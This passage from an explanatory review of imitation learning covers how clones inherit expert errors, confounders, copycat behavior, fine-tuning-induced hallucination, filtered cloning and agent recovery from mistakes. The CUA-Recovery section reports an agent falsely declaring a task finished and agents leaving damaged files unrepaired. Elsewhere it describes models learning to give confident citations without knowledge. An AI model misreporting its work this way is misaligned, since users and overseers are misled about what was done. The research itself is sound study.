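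The third model, trained on players rated up to 1,500, did not exceed that rating. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1,000 resembles a 1,500 player who makes random mistakes, but that a 1,500 player does not resemble a 2,000 player in the same way. If so, nearly all 1,500 players share the same error. The team found that players' choices varied less in the data with higher rating limits, as expected if this explanation is right. However, they could measure this only in positions that came up more than 100 times, which excludes most of the middle of the game, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

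The chess data did include outcomes, because each list of moves ends with the result of the game. Training did not favor the winner's moves, and the result could not help predict the moves because it came after them. But learning to predict the result may have helped the models recognize who was ahead.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, ran a cleaner test using a large network of facts about fictional people and places. They simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and were wrong about the rest. When 100 experts were each right about only 20% of the facts, a language model trained on their writing answered more than 80% of questions correctly at a temperature of 0, but close to 20% at a temperature of 1.

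Choosing the most common answer worked here, even though most individual answers were wrong, because the wrong answers were scattered. If 20 of 100 experts give a person's correct birthplace and the other 80 spread their guesses over dozens of towns, the correct answer still gets the most votes. A doctor choosing between two drugs has only one wrong option, so if 20% of doctors chose correctly, the wrong drug would get 80% of the votes.

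Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that real people often have the same misconceptions. They argue that a model can still learn the right answer if people write more about subjects they know well. In a second experiment, the simulated experts favored subjects they knew well to varying degrees. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

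That condition is reasonable for the internet, where lawyers write more about law than other people do. It is less safe to assume for a log of decisions, where the weight of an opinion depends on how many cases its holder handled. If 50 general doctors each see one patient with a rare disease and a specialist sees ten, a misconception that the general doctors share will appear in the log five times as often as the specialist's view.

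A model can sometimes give a correct answer that none of its experts knew. Abreu and colleagues asked a model questions that required one fact from each of two experts, such as the town where someone was born and the country that the town is in. The model got 34% of them right, and more than 60% when it wrote out the intermediate step. A method that relied on shortcuts got 20%. But the experts in this experiment made no false statements, and none of them had answered the combined questions, so the result does not show that a model can reach the truth when every expert has confidently written down the same wrong answer.

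### When the recorded answer is itself a decision

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2023), in *The Inversion Problem*, distinguish what an expert says in a particular case from what the expert would conclude on reflection. Engineers typically train X-ray programs to predict what radiologists said. Radiologists may make as much as 25% more errors at the end of a shift than at the start. They may also neglect how rare a disease is, or feel that a positive X-ray is due after a run of negative ones. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that a program trained this way will automate these biases along with the expertise. They also say that developers typically don't record how long the radiologist had been working.

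A program that reproduces the frequencies of radiologists' readings inherits their biases, but one that reports the reading they would most probably give inherits only some of them. Suppose rested radiologists misread 8% of X-rays and tired ones 10%, and the misreadings fall on different images. Most readings of each kind of image are still correct, so the second program can drop the errors caused by fatigue. The feeling that a positive is due depends on previous patients' X-rays, which have nothing to do with the current image, so much of its effect should average out. Neglecting how rare a disease is pushes most radiologists in the same direction, so the program would keep that error.

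The program often can't be checked against the patient's true condition, because the file contains only another opinion. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even a biopsy result is usually a pathologist's judgment of what the tissue shows.

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2017), in *Does Machine Learning Automate Moral Hazard and Error?*, argue that medical prediction algorithms can reproduce and even magnify errors in human judgment, because health data imperfectly measure both the facts about the patient and the result to predict. (*Moral hazard* is the economists' term for what happens when people don't bear the full cost of their choices, as when insurance pays for a test that a patient doesn't need.) Obermeyer's later talk, *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning* (2023), applied the question to blocked heart arteries. The blockage is a physical fact, but a model has to predict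 a particular database column, such as the result of a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. That result exists only if somebody ordered the test.

Before a diagnosis enters the record, the patient has to seek help, a doctor has to suspect the disease and order a test, and someone has to interpret the result and write it down. A model trained to predict the recorded diagnosis learns the combined effect of all these decisions.

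Suppose a hospital has two groups of 10,000 patients, and 10% of each group have a disease. The doctors test 80% of the first group and 40% of the second, without regard to who is sick, and the test is always accurate. The records will show 800 cases in the first group and 400 in the second. A model trained on these records will estimate the risk as 8% and 4%, although the true risk is 10% in both groups.

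Using the model to decide whom to test can strengthen the doctors' habit it has reproduced. If the hospital now tests everyone whose estimated risk is above 5%, it will test the whole first group and nobody in the second. The next year's records will show 1,000 cases in the first group and none in the second, and a model trained on them will estimate an even lower risk for the second group. The same process can worsen overuse. If doctors habitually test a group of patients who rarely benefit, the records will contain a diagnosis for nearly every mild case in that group, and a model trained on them will recommend still more testing.

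This arithmetic shows that a model can inherit a testing habit, but not how much of any real model's advice comes from one. To find out, a team could train the same model twice, once on records from a hospital that prescribes antibiotics freely and once on records from a hospital that doesn't, and give both versions the same new patients. If the first version recommended antibiotics more often, the difference would have to come from the records. The team would still have to rule out that the first hospital's patients had been sicker in ways the records didn't show.

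### Do coding models repeat programmers' oversights?

Expert mistakes are easier to identify in software because programmers later fix many of them. Patel, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?*, searched 35 popular open-source projects for pairs of changes in which the second repaired a defect the first had introduced. After filtering and running the code, they built a test from 212 pairs. Half the defects took more than 88 days to repair.

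One pair comes from Pytest, a program that runs tests on Python code. A contributor changed how Pytest recognizes a virtual environment, a folder holding a project's own copies of the packages it uses. The new version looked for a standard marker file. Reviewers approved the change, but environments made with the popular tool conda lacked that file, so Pytest began running the installed packages' own tests. The problem surfaced 23 days later.

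Patel and colleagues gave eleven models the code as it was before the first change, with a description of the task and no hint of the later defect. On average, the models completed the task 60.7% of the time, but they completed it and avoided the defect only 14.8% of the time. About three-quarters of their otherwise successful solutions failed the tests that came with the later repair. The best model, Claude Opus 5, completed the task and avoided the defect 24.5% of the time.

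The models could usually write the repair. When the team described the defect to five of them and asked for a fix, they succeeded 91.2% of the time. In one task, all eleven models had missed the need for a single line that saved a list of values so that the program could read it twice.

One would expect this from models that had learned from programmers with the same blind spots. In one case that looks especially like imitation, Claude Opus 5 took the same approach as the human programmer in aiohttp, a library for web connections, and produced the same defect.

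However, we can't distinguish copying from other causes with this study, and Patel and colleagues did not design it for that purpose. They selected tasks in which the original programmer had missed something, so those programmers would necessarily score zero. The missed problems may be hard for anyone to foresee. The task descriptions also didn't mention them, so even a person who had never read anyone else's code could miss them. Reinforcement learning could also be responsible, since rewarding a model for passing the stated tests does little to train it to look for problems outside them.

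It would help to have a matching set of tasks in which the human programmers had avoided a similar trap. If models fell mainly into the traps that had caught humans, even when the others were equally hard to spot, copying would be a more convincing explanation. The strongest evidence would come from changing only the training data, as in the experiments on chess and invented facts. A team could remove the faulty changes from a log, train a second model on the rest, and compare the two models.

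Patel and colleagues also tried instructing three models to consider edge cases and details the description might have left out. The share of tasks completed without the defect rose from 18.4% to 31.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 24.5% to 32.6% for Claude Opus 5, with only a small drop in the number of original tasks completed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the share fell from 17.0% to 13.7%. When the researchers instead asked Opus 5 to review its finished work, its share rose to 35.8%, but the reviews also broke working code, and the proportion of original tasks it completed dropped from 77.8% to 68.4%. Some of the oversights therefore come from default behavior that an instruction can change. Even so, 35.8% is far below the 91.5% of defects that Opus 5 repaired once it knew what they were.

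## Why can copying a sound decision do harm?

A model can learn a harmful policy from a log in which every expert decision was right, if the experts acted on information that the log omits.

### The missing tail light

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2020) describes a model that learns from overhead drone footage of highway traffic when to accelerate and when to brake. The footage shows each car's position and speed, but not the tail lights that the human drivers were watching.

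In a simplified version by Bareinboim and colleagues, the car in front slows down half the time, and the driver brakes exactly when that car's tail light comes on. The driver is always right. In the footage, drivers brake in half of the situations that look identical, so a clone brakes at random, also half the time, and is right in only 50% of cases.

Suppose the car in front slows down in 10% of cases. The clone brakes at random in 10% of cases, so it misses nine out of ten occasions when it needs to brake. Always taking the most probable action can remove experts' slips, but here it makes the problem worse because the model never brakes. That model would still agree with the drivers in 90% of the records.

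The guarantee that a clone will perform about as well as the expert assumes that both have the same information, so it does not apply here. The tail light, together with the slowing it signals, is a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the action and the outcome.

A model often ties an action to a visible feature that happened to accompany the real reason for it, an error researchers call *causal confusion*. If traffic in the driving footage often slowed near one exit, the model may learn to brake near that exit, even on an empty road. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee from demonstrations in which the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works in every demonstration but fails when someone moves the bowl.

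### When can a copy match the expert?

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim proved that cloning matches the expert's average result if the model has every input the expert used and no other hidden factor is associated with the expert's action. They also showed that weaker conditions are sometimes enough.

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2021) describes a driver who reacts to car horns and a model that imitates the driver using cameras but no microphone. If the cameras cover the front, back and side, the model can infer from the other cars' positions when a horn would sound, and can then drive as well as the human. Without the side camera, no policy in this example does better than a coin flip.

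A diagram can show which case applies. For the tail light it has three arrows, each running from a cause to an effect:

- tail light → braking
- tail light → safety
- braking → safety

The test has three steps:

1. Delete every arrow that leaves the action. Here that removes "braking → safety".
2. Find the connections that remain between the action and the outcome. One is left: braking ← tail light → safety.
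3. Look for a set of recorded features, available before the action, that blocks every remaining connection when the model uses them as inputs.

Only the tail light would block the connection, and the footage doesn't show it. In the horn example, the connection runs braking ← horn ← positions of other cars → safety, and the positions block it.

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim call this the *π-backdoor criterion*. If a blocking set exists, a clone that uses exactly those inputs matches the expert's results. If none exists, the diagram alone can't guarantee a match, though the particular numbers in the data sometimes make one possible. The outcome has to appear in the diagram even if it was never recorded.

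The criterion also shows why an extra input can do harm. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) describes a four-legged robot crossing a maze. The expert controller has access to the direction the robot is facing, but the learner has only a compass that the wind disturbs. The wind also affects how hard the goal is to reach.

The robot's direction and the wind are separate causes of the compass reading. Knowing the reading links them, because if the compass points east while the robot faces north, the wind probably moved the needle. Using the compass therefore adds a statistical link between action and outcome. In training, the learner might find that the expert turns right whenever the compass points east, because an eastward gust causes both. After the wind changes, the same rule steers the robot into walls. The criterion excludes the compass and keeps the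 robot's position, joint angles and speed.

### Sequences of decisions

Kumor and colleagues extended the criterion to tasks with several decisions. They check the last action first and work backward, assuming at each step that the model, not the expert, will take all later actions. An action passes if recorded features block its remaining connections to the outcome, or if it no longer affects the outcome once the model takes the later actions.

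Suppose a nurse sets a provisional rate for a patient's drip, partly from how pale the patient looks, which nobody writes down. An hour later a doctor sets the final rate from a blood test, and only the final rate affects recovery. A model can't copy the nurse properly without knowing how pale the patient looked, but this does no harm if the model sets the final rate from the blood test alone. If it also uses the provisional rate, its error in copying the nurse can carry over into the final rate.

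Applying the full criterion to tasks with a thousand steps takes too much computation, so Tagor and colleagues checked only a sliding window of recent steps. They tested this approach on simulated robots with hidden factors such as wind. Ordinary imitation methods almost never reached the goal. Cloning with the correct inputs achieved 89% of the expert's success rate in a medium maze. This fell to 71% in a large maze and 31% in a longer task with a humanoid robot, because small errors still compounded.

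Two methods that combined the correct inputs with practice in the simulator reached about 90% of the expert's success rate on average. One of them gives a reward of 1 for each step in the expert's records and 0 for each of the robot's own steps, so its practice doesn't use outcomes. The team had built the hidden factors into the simulations, so it knew the correct diagram. A hospital would have to draw its diagram from medical knowledge and couldn't fully confirm it from the log.

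### Copying the previous action

A driver waits at a red light for 60 video frames, then drives for 40. A model that always repeats the previous action predicts every frame correctly except the one in which the light turns green, but when the model controls the car, it never leaves the light.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) called this the *copycat problem*. It arises when an expert's actions change slowly and the model can infer the previous action from its inputs. Engineers often give a driving model several video frames because a single frame doesn't show speed, but those frames also show what the driver just did.

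Researchers trained clones to imitate experts controlling six simulated robots, showing the clones joint positions from two successive moments but no speeds. They then trained a separate network to predict each clone's or expert's next action from its previous nine. The network's squared error was 3 to 38 times smaller for the clones than for the experts, so the clones repeated themselves much more. Some clones trained to make a robot run never started moving.

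As a remedy, Wen and colleagues trained the model to discard information about the previous action, except what the next action also reveals. For a hopping robot, one version of this remedy predicted the expert's next action with about ten times the squared error of the ordinary clone, but it scored 683 points to the clone's 293. The expert scored 1,780. Choosing between the two models by how well they predicted the log would therefore have selected the one that performed worse.

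In 2022, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues explained in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* how hidden information leads to such repetition. Their example amounts to a game with five buttons, one of which is correct for the whole round. The expert knows which one and presses it 80% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. After each press, a light shows whether the button was correct, but it is wrong 30% of the time. The learner sees the light but doesn't know which button is correct.

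Suppose the learner presses button 1 at random and the light indicates a mistake. The chance that button 1 is correct is now about 10%. But the clone has learned from records in which an expert did the pressing, so it treats its own random press as an expert's choice. It estimates the chance as

$$\frac{0.8 \times 0.3}{0.8 \times 0.3 + 4 \times 0.05 \times 0.7} \approx 63\%.$$

The clone is therefore likely to press button 1 again, and it treats each press as further evidence that the button is correct. With these settings, the simulated clone repeated its first choice indefinitely and was right in only one round in five. A learner trained to recognize its presses as its own eventually matched the expert.

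Some newer robot policies don't have this fault. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025), Torne, Tang and colleagues found that policies trained to output one best-guess action still repeated themselves too much. But the actions of diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually refining random noise, depended far less on earlier actions than the expert's did. Training long-history diffusion policies to predict past actions as well as future ones tripled their success rate. However, *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026) reports that policies trained this way did not always benefit from longer histories.

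Hiding the previous action doesn't reliably fix the problem either. *Aero-VPA* (2026) describes a drone policy that copied its last velocity command. When the team withheld the command, the policy relied on the drone's measured velocity instead, which carries much of the same information.

### Noise that the expert didn't know about

Sometimes a hidden factor changes the recorded action without the expert knowing. Suppose an airline analyst raises a fare by $10 whenever a competitor's fare rises by $10. The airline then adds its fuel costs, which the analyst doesn't know, and the log records only the final fare. Fuel costs also push up the competitor's fare.

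When fuel causes the competitor to raise its fare by $10, the log shows a $20 increase, of which the analyst chose $10 and fuel added the other $10. When the competitor raises its fare by $10 for another reason, the log shows only the analyst's $10. If both kinds of increase are equally common, a clone learns to add $15, although the analyst's rule was to add $10.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, developed a way to remove such noise while keeping what the expert knew. In their ticket-pricing example, the analyst also knows about seasonal demand and special events that the log omits. They write the recorded action as

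$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u_t) + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $s_t$ is the recorded situation, $u_t$ is what only the expert knew, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the noise. A good copy should include the effect of $u_t$ as far as past records reveal it, and leave out $\varepsilon_t$.

The method relies on today's fuel costs, which are the noise here, being unrelated to fuel costs from more than $k$ weeks ago. Records older than that then can't help predict today's fuel costs, but they can still help predict the competitor's fare. The part of that fare they predict is therefore unrelated to today's fuel costs, and the airline's fare follows it dollar for dollar. Statisticians call the older records an *instrument*, a variable that shifts the situation but is unrelated to the noise.

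Training has two stages. One model learns to generate the most recent $k$ steps and the next action from the older history. A second model, the policy, then learns to predict the generated actions from the generated histories. The goal is a policy $\pi$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[a_t - \pi(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}] = 0,$$

where $h_t$ is the history up to step $t$. In other words, among cases with the same older history, the policy's actions must equal the recorded ones on average.

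In a simulation of ticket pricing, this policy came closest to the expert, while ordinary cloning did little better than random pricing. Giving the clone the full history didn't help unless the method also dealt with the noise. Removing the noise but ignoring the expert's extra knowledge gave intermediate results. The policy's advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer and had almost disappeared by $k = 20$, because records from 20 steps earlier contained little information about current demand.

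The method needs noise that simply adds to the action and an upper limit on how long that noise lasts, which the data generally can't confirm. Shao and colleagues warn that the method is often unsuitable for healthcare, where hidden factors typically combine with actions in more complicated ways.

### Answers that rest on knowledge the model lacks

A lawyer answers a question by citing a case that the lawyer knows but that was absent from a language model's earlier training data. After training on thousands of such answers, the model may learn to give a specific citation whether or not it has information about a relevant case. The AI researcher John Schulman made a similar argument in 2023.

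In 2024 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tested the effect of including unfamiliar facts in fine-tuning. According to the summary in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), models learned these facts more slowly than familiar ones, and afterward made more mistakes about things they had previously known.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, reproduced the result and looked for its cause. They fine-tuned a small model on 8,000 facts it knew and 8,000 it didn't. Its accuracy on other facts it had known before fine-tuning reached 93%, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unfamiliar facts. When they trained only on familiar facts, accuracy stayed high.

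The damage apparently came mainly from interference, in which learning about new places disturbed what the model had stored about real cities with similar-sounding names. If the model had simply learned to answer without knowing, any unfamiliar facts should have caused similar damage. To test this, the team taught it which countries a set of invented places were in, giving some places realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others random codes. With 10,000 invented places, realistic names reduced accuracy on real places by 10.3 points and codes by only 2.1. With a million, realistic names reduced it by 39 points, while codes never reduced it by more than 4.

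This is good evidence against Schulman's explanation for the loss of familiar facts. But the experiment counted only wrong answers to questions the model could originally answer, while Schulman's argument mainly concerns questions it never could. For such questions, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a 2024 analysis in which models' answers imitated the answers to unfamiliar questions in their training data. Learned overconfidence and interference could occur in the same model.

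Kaplan and colleagues reduced the 15-point loss to about 2 points by penalizing the model when its predictions moved too far from those of an earlier version of itself. The penalty protects the model's existing knowledge but doesn't train it to detect gaps in that knowledge.

A newer training method creates the same mismatch between teacher and student. In *on-policy self-distillation*, a model writes a solution, and a second copy that has seen the correct answer shows how it would have continued at each token. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, warn that the first copy can learn shortcuts that depend on information it won't have when it is used. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) found that giving the second copy more information made the trained model express less uncertainty. The trained model learned confidence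 that was reasonable for a copy that had seen the answer, but it had to work without the answer. The method has improved results on science questions and programming, but it reduced performance in the paper's mathematics tests, possibly because the training problems covered too few of the types of problem tested.

### What more data can't fix

Another million hours of drone footage would show more precisely that drivers brake half the time, but it still wouldn't show when to brake. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim show that a copy can't be guaranteed to match the expert if two possible worlds produce identical records and no single policy matches the expert in both. We can't tell those worlds apart by collecting more records, as with the two infection drugs.

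Recording what the expert saw or heard helps. A camera at the driver's eye level would capture the tail light, and a microphone would capture the horn. A company could attach the case to the question the lawyer answered, so that the model learns to cite a document it has been given. But adding every available sensor can backfire, as the maze robot's compass shows, so someone has to identify the inputs the expert used.

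Experts can often say which inputs they used that the log omits. Suppose doctors discharge 80% of patients with a certain set of test results and admit the rest. The admissions could be mistakes, or those patients could have looked gray and sweaty, which the log doesn't record. A model that always copies the most common decision would avoid the mistakes, but it would also send the gray, sweaty patients home. Asking the doctors about 50 of the admissions might show which explanation is right. But people's accounts of their own reasons can be incomplete, and a model can't use a reason that depends on something it can't observe.

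Letting the learner act while an expert corrects it, as DAgger does, can also help. When a car waits at a green light, the expert can tell it to go, which breaks the habit of repeating the last action. In Wen and colleagues' tests, a walking robot trained with 1,000 corrections scored 2,170, close to the expert's 2,428. Their best method without corrections scored 1,296. For the humanoid robot, however, even 500,000 corrections brought the score to only 812, against the expert's 4,963.

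Practice works best when the learner's own observations eventually reveal what the expert knew. A driving model that can't see tail lights may still detect the car ahead slowing a second later. *PAST* (2026) proves that practice can teach nothing when the information stays hidden. In its example, an answer is a string of zeros and ones that is correct if every digit is the same. The teacher knows in advance what the student's last digit will be and writes that digit in every position, so it always succeeds. The student has no information about the last digit until it appears, so the teacher's advice averages out to a coin flip at every position. With ten digits, the student succeeds 0.2% of the time both before and after training.

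Before fine-tuning a language model, a developer can ask it each question several times to see whether it already knows the answer. Several projects cited in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* fine-tune only on facts the model already knows. A developer could also replace the answers the model doesn't know with "I don't know", so that it learns to imitate an expert who has only the model's knowledge.

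## What is lost when only successful examples are kept?

The easiest way to use a log's outcome labels is *filtered cloning*, which is behavioral cloning on only the trajectories judged successful. Developers of language models often do this. For example, a model writes many solutions to each mathematics problem, a program checks the answers, and the developers continue training the model on the correct solutions.

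Filtered cloning usually works better than copying everything, but it loses information. Successes alone don't show how often people tried each method, and a log of clean successes has few examples of anyone noticing a mistake and fixing it.

### Why a bad method can dominate the successes

Suppose a company has records of 1,000 attempts to move a customer's database to a new server. Its engineers used a quick, risky method 800 times and a careful one 200 times, on equally difficult jobs. The risky method works 30% of the time and the careful one 80%.

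| Method | Attempts | Successes | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 800 | 240 | 560 |
| Careful | 200 | 160 | 40 |

The engineers succeeded in 40% of their attempts. Of the 400 successes, 60% used the risky method. A filtered clone that reproduces these proportions uses the risky method 60% of the time and succeeds in $0.6 \times 30\% + 0.4 \times 80\% = 50\%$ of its attempts, which is better than the engineers' 40%. But a filtered clone that always takes the most common action always uses the risky method and succeeds only 30% of the time, even though it learned only from successes.

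The risky method appears more often among the successes because the engineers tried it four times as often. The careful method has a higher success rate, but calculating that rate requires the failures, which the filter discarded. The careful method would be the more common one among the successes only if it made up more than 27% of all attempts.

More generally, the filtered clone's probability of taking an action is proportional to how often the experts took it multiplied by how often it worked. If $J_0$ is the experts' success rate in one kind of case, an exact filtered clone succeeds at the rate

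$$J_1 = J_0 + \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{J_0},$$

where $p$ is the success rate of the method used and $\text{Var}(p)$ is its variance across the experts' attempts. For the database moves, the variance is 0.04 and the gain is $0.04 / 0.4 = 0.1$.

The variance can't be negative, so a clone that samples its actions this way never does worse than the experts. But it gains little when nearly all the experts do the same thing. In world 2 of the infection example, where 90% of patients get the worse drug, keeping only the cured patients would raise the clone's cure rate from 62% to 62.6%. If every doctor gave the worse drug, filtering would change nothing. Filtered cloning can therefore reduce errors made by a few experts much more easily than errors that most of them make.

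### A lower bound on success

In a long task almost every trajectory is different, so nobody can count the attempts for each method. Building on older results from reinforcement learning, Qin and Springenberg (2025) show in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* that filtered cloning still indirectly optimizes for a higher success rate.

Let $R(\tau)$ be 1 if trajectory $\tau$ succeeded and 0 if it failed. Write $\pi_0$ for the experts' policy, $\pi$ for a new policy, and $u(\tau) = \pi(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau)$ for how much more likely the new policy is to produce that trajectory. If the new policy takes only actions that appear in the log, its success rate is a weighted average over the experts' trajectories:

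$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[u(\tau)\,R(\tau)].$$

For any positive number $u$, it is true that $u \ge 1 + \log u$. Substituting this gives

$$J(\pi) \ge J_0 \left(1 + \mathbb{E}_{+}[\log \pi(\tau) - \log \pi_0(\tau)]\right),$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{+}$ is the average over successful trajectories only. The new policy appears on the right only in $\log \pi(\tau)$, and its average over the successes is what cloning maximizes when it trains on them. Filtered cloning therefore maximizes a lower bound on the success rate.

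The two sides of $u \ge 1 + \log u$ are equal only when $u = 1$, as Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, point out in their version of the proof. The bound is therefore exact for a policy identical to the experts' and loosens as the policy moves away from the data. In the database example it loosens quickly:

| Share of attempts using the careful method | True success rate | Lower bound |
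|---|---|---|
| 20% (the engineers) | 40% | 40% |
| 40% (the filtered clone) | 50% | 44% |
| 70% | 65% | 37% |
| 95% | 77.5% | −2% |
| 100% | 80% | minus infinity |

The filtered clone has the highest bound of any policy. Moving further toward the careful method would keep raising the true success rate but lower the bound. The best policy's bound is minus infinity, because that policy gives zero probability to 240 recorded successes, and the log loss is infinite at zero probability.

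Even a loose bound can be useful. Qin and Springenberg include results for simulated robots on a scale where about 0 is random behavior and 100 is expert behavior. The logs came from a robot at many stages of its training, so their quality varied widely. For a hopping robot, cloning all the trajectories scored 18.1 and cloning the best tenth scored 75.9. For a walking robot, the scores were 26.0 and 62.5. The best offline reinforcement learning methods in the comparison used the rewards of all the trajectories and scored 95.0 for the hopping robot and 81.8 for the walking robot.

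A strict filter can also discard useful examples and leave too little data. In a simulated kitchen, cloning the full set of successful demonstrations scored 62.5, while cloning only a selected 5% of them scored 28.9.

### What happens in a second round?

Suppose the first filtered clone makes 1,000 database moves. It uses the risky method 600 times and succeeds 180 times, and uses the careful method 400 times and succeeds 320 times. Only 36% of these 500 successes used the risky method, so a second clone trained on them succeeds 62% of the time.

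| Policy | Share using the risky method | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 80% | 40% |
| First clone | 60% | 50% |
| Second clone | 36% | 62% |
| Third clone | 17% | 71% |
| Fourth clone | 7% | 76% |

Each round multiplies the odds of choosing the risky method by 3/8, the ratio of the two success rates. With enough rounds, the overall success rate approaches the careful method's 80%.

This depends on the clone continuing to try both methods. If the first clone always chooses the more common method, all 1,000 of its attempts use the risky method, and so do its 300 successes. The second clone and all later ones then learn nothing about the careful method.

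Repeating the process also requires someone to let the clone act and check the results. This is easy for mathematics problems, but a hospital can't try each new clone on another thousand patients. Even where it is easy, the process selects for whatever the check measures. If a risky move passes today's check but corrupts records next month, every round will select for it.

### How failures can help without anyone copying them

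Qin and Springenberg use a game with two levers to illustrate the problem. Pulling the left lever wins half the time, and pulling the right lever always wins. The demonstrator pulls them equally often, so two-thirds of the successes come from the right lever. A clone trained only on those successes still pulls the left lever a third of the time and wins 5/6 of its games, although it could win all of them by always pulling the right one.

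The remedy weights each success by $\pi(\tau)/\pi_0(\tau)$ and updates the weights as the policy changes. In the database example, the denominator is how often the engineers tried that method. A careful success comes to count for more than a risky one, and the policy moves toward the careful method until it uses nothing else. The training examples still exclude the failures, but the failures affect $\pi_0$, which describes all the attempts. If $\pi_0$ is unknown, engineers can estimate it by cloning the full log, so they need to keep the failures at least long enough to count them.

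The weights become unreliable in long tasks because they multiply across steps. A policy that is 1.2 times as likely as the experts to take each of 50 recorded actions gives that trajectory a weight of about 9,100, and a few such trajectories could dominate training. Qin and Springenberg limit the weights to prevent this, but doing so also limits how far the policy can improve.

Dividing by the experts' frequencies is essential. Another training method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning, weights each example only by the probability the model currently gives it. In the database example, this would strengthen whichever method was more common among the successes, and the model would end up always using the risky one. Zhu and colleagues prove that this weighting gives a tighter bound than ordinary cloning, but they find that it can make a model concentrate on a shrinking part of its data. The weighting raised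 a small model's average score from 12.6% to 27.8% when they trained it on mathematics, but the same model's score fell from 65.3% to 45.7% when they trained it on medical exam questions. A penalty for moving too far from the original model prevented this drop.

Training can also use failures directly, for example by raising the log-probability of successes and lowering that of failures. But a log-probability has no lower limit, so training can keep improving this objective by making already unlikely failures even less likely. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, found that a language model trained this way improved at first and then collapsed, and most of its answers no longer had a usable form.

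Their solution reduces a failure's weight as the model becomes less likely to produce it, so a mistake the model has almost stopped making has almost no further effect on training. The team tested this on school mathematics problems, with the model attempting each training question 16 times. Training on the correct attempts alone was stable but gave substantially lower accuracy than training on both correct and incorrect attempts. The best results came when correct attempts had only about 10% to 20% of the total weight.

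Training only on successes keeps the model near the policy that produced them, so it soon learns little more from a fixed log. Offline reinforcement learning avoids this by estimating each action's value from both good and bad results.

More failures don't always help, however. In a later experiment, Le Roux and colleagues kept only one correct solution to each problem and filled the rest of the training set with wrong ones. After several rounds on the school problems, accuracy reached 79.6%, compared with 75.4% with ordinary sampling. The approach worked less well early in training on harder competition problems, where the model rarely succeeded and training needed every correct solution.

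### The missing recoveries

Keeping only clean successes removes the situations that follow a mistake. A log of drivers who always stay in the middle of the lane has the same gap, because it never shows a car drifting toward the edge. For an agent operating a computer, the equivalent of drifting may be opening the wrong file and copying its figures into three other documents.

*CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied mistakes by agents that use a computer through its screen, mouse, keyboard and command line. In one case, an agent had to repeat a user's usual order from a salad restaurant. It failed to open the order history at step 3 but carried on, and the mistake became evident only at step 43, when the agent wrongly reported that it had finished. Across 619 failed attempts by six agents, half of the errors that became evident did so at least 17 steps after they were made.

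Existing training data rarely contain such cases. Of the seven earlier collections the team compared, four had only perfect trajectories. Only one included explicit corrections, and each of those immediately followed a single mistake that researchers had inserted.

The team made recovery examples from real failures in four steps:

1. Let an agent attempt a task, and keep the attempt if it fails.
2. Find the action that caused the failure, and restore the computer to its state at that point or up to 25 steps later.
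3. Let a model continue from there, with hints about what went wrong, until an attempt passes an automatic check.
4. Remove the hints, and train a model to produce the successful continuation from the faulty history.

If the model being trained couldn't find a continuation, a stronger model supplied one. This produced 8,577 recoveries. For comparison, the team trained a second copy of the model on the same number of tokens from ordinary successful attempts at the same group of tasks.

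| Training data | Noticed the earlier error | Average share of requirements met | Completed the task in at least one of three tries | Completed tasks from a clean start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 19.9% | 5.0% | 0.2% | 9.2% |
| Successes | 23.6% | 10.7% | 0.3% | 13.8% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 16.1% | 1.9% | 24.5% |

The first three columns of results come from attempts that began after one of the original model's errors. Training on successes raised the rate at which the model detected these errors by 3.7 percentage points, and training on recoveries raised it by 15.3. Both copies trained on the same amount of text, so the amount alone can't explain the difference. Some of the advantage could still come from the stronger model's contributions.

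Noticing an error is much easier than repairing it, and the model still almost never completed the task. Other agents had the same difficulty. On average, the six agents completed 15.6% of attempts when they noticed the inherited error and 12.2% when they did not. They often identified a problem but left the damaged files as they were, or fixed only some of the consequences.

The measure of noticing also has a weakness. Every case in the test contained an error, so a model that always treated earlier work as wrong would score well. The clean-start results reduce this concern, because a model that kept looking for nonexistent mistakes would probably do worse on fresh tasks, and this one completed far more of them. It also improved from 24.1% to 34.9% on tasks using live websites outside its training environment.

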